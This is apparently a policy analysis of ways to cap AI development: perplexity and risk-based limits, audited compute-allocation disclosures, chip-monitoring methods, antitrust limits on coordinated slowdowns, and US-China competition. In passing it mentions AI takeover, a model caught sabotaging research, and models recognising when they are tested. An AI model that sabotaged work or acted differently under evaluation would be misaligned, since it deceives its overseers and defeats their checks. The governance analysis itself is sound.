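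A more serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pre-training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. A perplexity limit would have missed almost all of that progress. Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges, including this one. Another is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, so as models approach it, a small improvement could mean a large jump in ability. The 2026 paper *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* shows theoretically that a more accurate model can get a worse score if its confidence has grown faster than its accuracy.

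Assessed risk is the quantity a government cares about. In the AI Futures Project's version, several outside groups would get the same access as a company's employees and estimate the danger from its work over a coming period. The government would then combine their estimates, using the same weights for every company. Even defining the disaster is difficult. If a takeover counts only after a billion people are dead, the measure registers it far too late. If the threshold is instead that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, experts may disagree about whether it has been met.

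Officials can add up operations, chips and hours of research computing, and they could add up risk estimates if they trusted the estimates. They can't add up index or perplexity scores, because ten models that each score 150 are not equivalent to one that scores 1,500.

### Auditing a company's compute

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI, short of switching off the chips, requires outsiders to know what companies use their chips for. His colleagues Larsen and Dean have worked out how outsiders could learn this.

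Each company would log all its computing in a database. Each entry would list the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research would also link to the code, the data and any AI agent that had started the job. Entries for customers' work would record the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trained on the results.

The company would then convert its different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. The conversion rate affects the measured share of compute used for research. Suppose a company uses 10,000 new chips for research and 90,000 H100s for customers. Research takes up 25% of its compute if a new chip counts as three H100s, but only 18% if it counts as two. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to publish their rates.

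AI tools and human reviewers would next sort each job into capabilities work or other work, and the company would estimate how much of its compute was idle. It would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company that isn't slowing down, the figures are:

| Use | Share of compute |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
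| Safeguards against misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Customers' work that the company also trains on | 2% |

Each report would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not counted as capabilities work, and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Larsen and Dean would first include the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial disclosures or another channel where a false statement brings real liability. They expect chief executives would then check the figures carefully to protect themselves.

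Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report. Lifland divides this into checking that the chips the auditor can see are doing what the company claims and checking that the company has no other chips.

Larsen and Dean think the basic version would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown. With extra auditing measures, they estimate that the error could be kept to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6 percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reported spending 20% on capabilities research, the figure in their example of a slowdown, could really be spending 26%. That would still be a large cut from 66%. This is an estimate of how well a design should work, and it might work less well in practice.

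It also rests on a judgement about what counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean include anything that makes models more capable, even safety research that does so as a side effect. They admit that they cannot define the category precisely, but argue that the exact boundary does not matter as long as permitted work cannot speed up capabilities much, which is a demanding condition. In August the AI Futures Project itself expected regulators to find the distinction very difficult, because companies know more about their own research than officials do and most projects mix the two kinds of work.

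A narrower category might be easier to police. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that officials specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and encourage companies to move resources away from them only after a threshold has been passed. Officials would have fewer jobs to classify, but would have to decide when the threshold had been reached.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a share

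A licensing agency has to decide whether each model is safe enough. The AI Futures Project thinks companies would press assessors to find their models harmless, and that few institutions could resist this for long. A biased assessor is also hard to catch, because nobody can prove the verdict was wrong. If officials instead let a company exceed a compute limit, the logs and electricity bills would show it.

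Sorting research projects also takes judgement, but an auditor's mistakes about compute have a limited effect. If a reviewer misclassifies a project that uses half a percent of a company's chips, the total is wrong by half a percentage point, and a second reviewer can check the same code. If a licensing agency misjudges a model, the whole model is wrongly sold or wrongly kept off the market. Risk estimates can also be wrong by far more than 6%. For nuclear reactors, which engineers have studied for decades, estimates of the accident rate differ by a factor of 250.

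Models may also become harder to assess. Pachocki expects that, as they improve, the main methods of checking their behaviour will work less well and models will more often recognise when they are being tested. A model's behaviour in a test does not affect a count of chip-hours.

A good risk assessment would still be more useful than a compute count. If a company caught its model trying to sabotage research, a regulator assessing risk could require it to withdraw the model, while a compute cap would treat the company the same as its more careful rivals. This is why the AI Futures Project ranked a limit on risk as the ideal rule, though the hardest to introduce.

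Licensing also depends on compute accounting more than its supporters tend to say. Lifland points out that approving each training run in advance does little unless auditors can confirm that no other run is under way on chips they don't monitor. If a new model had to go through a waiting period before it could help build the next one, auditors would also have to check that nobody was using it early. A licensing agency would therefore need most of the counting system that a cap requires, and would have to judge models as well.

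### What inspectors and chips can already prove

Auditors with access to a company's systems and the government behind them could probably enforce an American limit. Under a treaty, the United States and China would have to check each other, and neither would rely on the other's auditors. Ansari sorted 20 ways of monitoring or restricting chips by how close they are to working. These are some of the main ones:

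| Method | Readiness | How well it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' billing records | In use | Good for each company's own customers |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Ready where operators cooperate | 95% accurate in tests on ten model designs |
| Inspections of data centres | Ready | Reliable, but takes many people and is not continuous |
| Locating a chip by how quickly it answers a signal | Near | Could cost less than $1 million over several years |
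| Secure chip features that prove what a chip ran | Needs research | Work on a single H100, while frontier runs use thousands of chips |
| Meters on the chip that count operations | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Training runs that start only if several governments sign | Speculative | No prototype |

The tools that would be most useful between rival governments are the least developed, which is a problem for treaties. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to get enough of them into use. If work began now, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Members of the AI Futures Project, whose median forecasts for full automation of coding range from 2027 to 2030, would want strict limits in place by then.

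Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about some parts of the problem. They think governments could already track new chips, because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They also think governments could control known data centres by putting inspectors, cameras and power meters in them. If inspectors were still unsure what a site was doing, they could cut its power and check that it stayed off.

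A government can verify today that chips are switched off, but it cannot yet easily verify that another country's chips are serving customers rather than doing research. The AI Futures Project similarly warns that countries that reached an agreement without preparing for it might have to shut down most of their AI chips at first.

Finding undeclared data centres is the hardest part. In one study, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that this is a single study based on public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Ownership records leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Governments would mostly need to search only once, because after they began tracking new chips, few of those chips could reach an undeclared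 site.

The difficulty of enforcing a total depends heavily on where governments set the limit. Running at full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' treaty, 10²⁴ operations, in little more than a day, but would take more than three years to reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷. A treaty with the higher ceiling could therefore rely largely on satellites, while one with the lower ceiling would also need inspectors, whistleblowers and good sales records. As training methods improved, governments would have to lower either ceiling and look for smaller and smaller sites.

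### May competitors agree on a limit?

Companies that agreed on a total among themselves might be breaking American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bars agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or simply restricting output, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge others under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

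The wording of an AI agreement could decide which approach a court takes. The firm thinks a promise to slow down together would look much worse than a joint investment in safety research that let each company set its own timetable. If a court decided the agreement was simply a restriction on output, a safety justification probably wouldn't save it.

On 21 September, nine days after Amodei called for a slower pace, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally coordinating a slowdown. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the suit claims that this could harm paying subscribers.

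Antitrust lawyers disagree about such agreements. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies limited their options by talking about slowing down when they could have presented their plan as joint work on safety, with later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law already protects them.

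The same article mentions a European case in which several carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. An agreement to keep AI models below a certain ability would also have rivals promise not to improve their products. But the AI companies would be holding back a technology that might endanger the public, rather than one that protected it.

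American officials mostly doubt that AI companies need special treatment. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported on 7 October that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that any leading AI company with a concern could have a meeting. A 2014 government statement allows rivals to share technical information about cyberattacks. This is a useful model for sharing safety findings, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether existing law was enough.

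Antitrust law mainly restricts private agreements, such as the common limits that Pachocki proposed, and not a cap that Congress imposed. A company can also let in outside auditors, publish its own compute shares or limit its own research without an agreement with a rival. But Mowshowitz thinks securities law makes new disclosures risky, so Anthropic may find it hard to publish perplexity scores before the quiet period after its stock market listing ends on 14 December.

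### Developers in other countries

An American cap would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because China relies on American models and methods.

That estimate implies that Chinese progress would slow by about half. Closing a six-month gap would take seven and a half months at 80% of the present speed, a year at half speed, and two years at a quarter. The answer therefore depends mostly on how much Chinese companies rely on American work, which outsiders can't observe directly.

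The real figure might be shorter. Estimates of the present gap already range from three to seven months, and SemiAnalysis shows why no single number should be trusted too far, since each depends on the tests chosen. A halt would also leave existing American models on sale, so Chinese companies could keep learning from them for a while. And the AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against foreign governments' hackers, who could shorten the gap much faster than Chinese researchers could.

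Other things might lengthen the time China needs to catch up. The November rule on renting chips could slow Chinese companies if officials enforce it strictly. A slowdown would also give American companies time to improve their security, and the AI Futures Project suggests that the American lead in the most capable systems might grow as a result. A 15% cap on research would let American companies keep improving their models, so China would need longer to catch up than after a complete halt.

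The AI Futures Project sees the year as time the United States could use for safety work. It also hopes China would adopt its own limits, either because it shares the same worries or through a later agreement. If China did not, and seemed about to take the lead, the group says the United States could speed up again. An American cap on those terms would limit the total only until a competitor came close to taking the lead, and companies would know this when they planned how many chips to buy.
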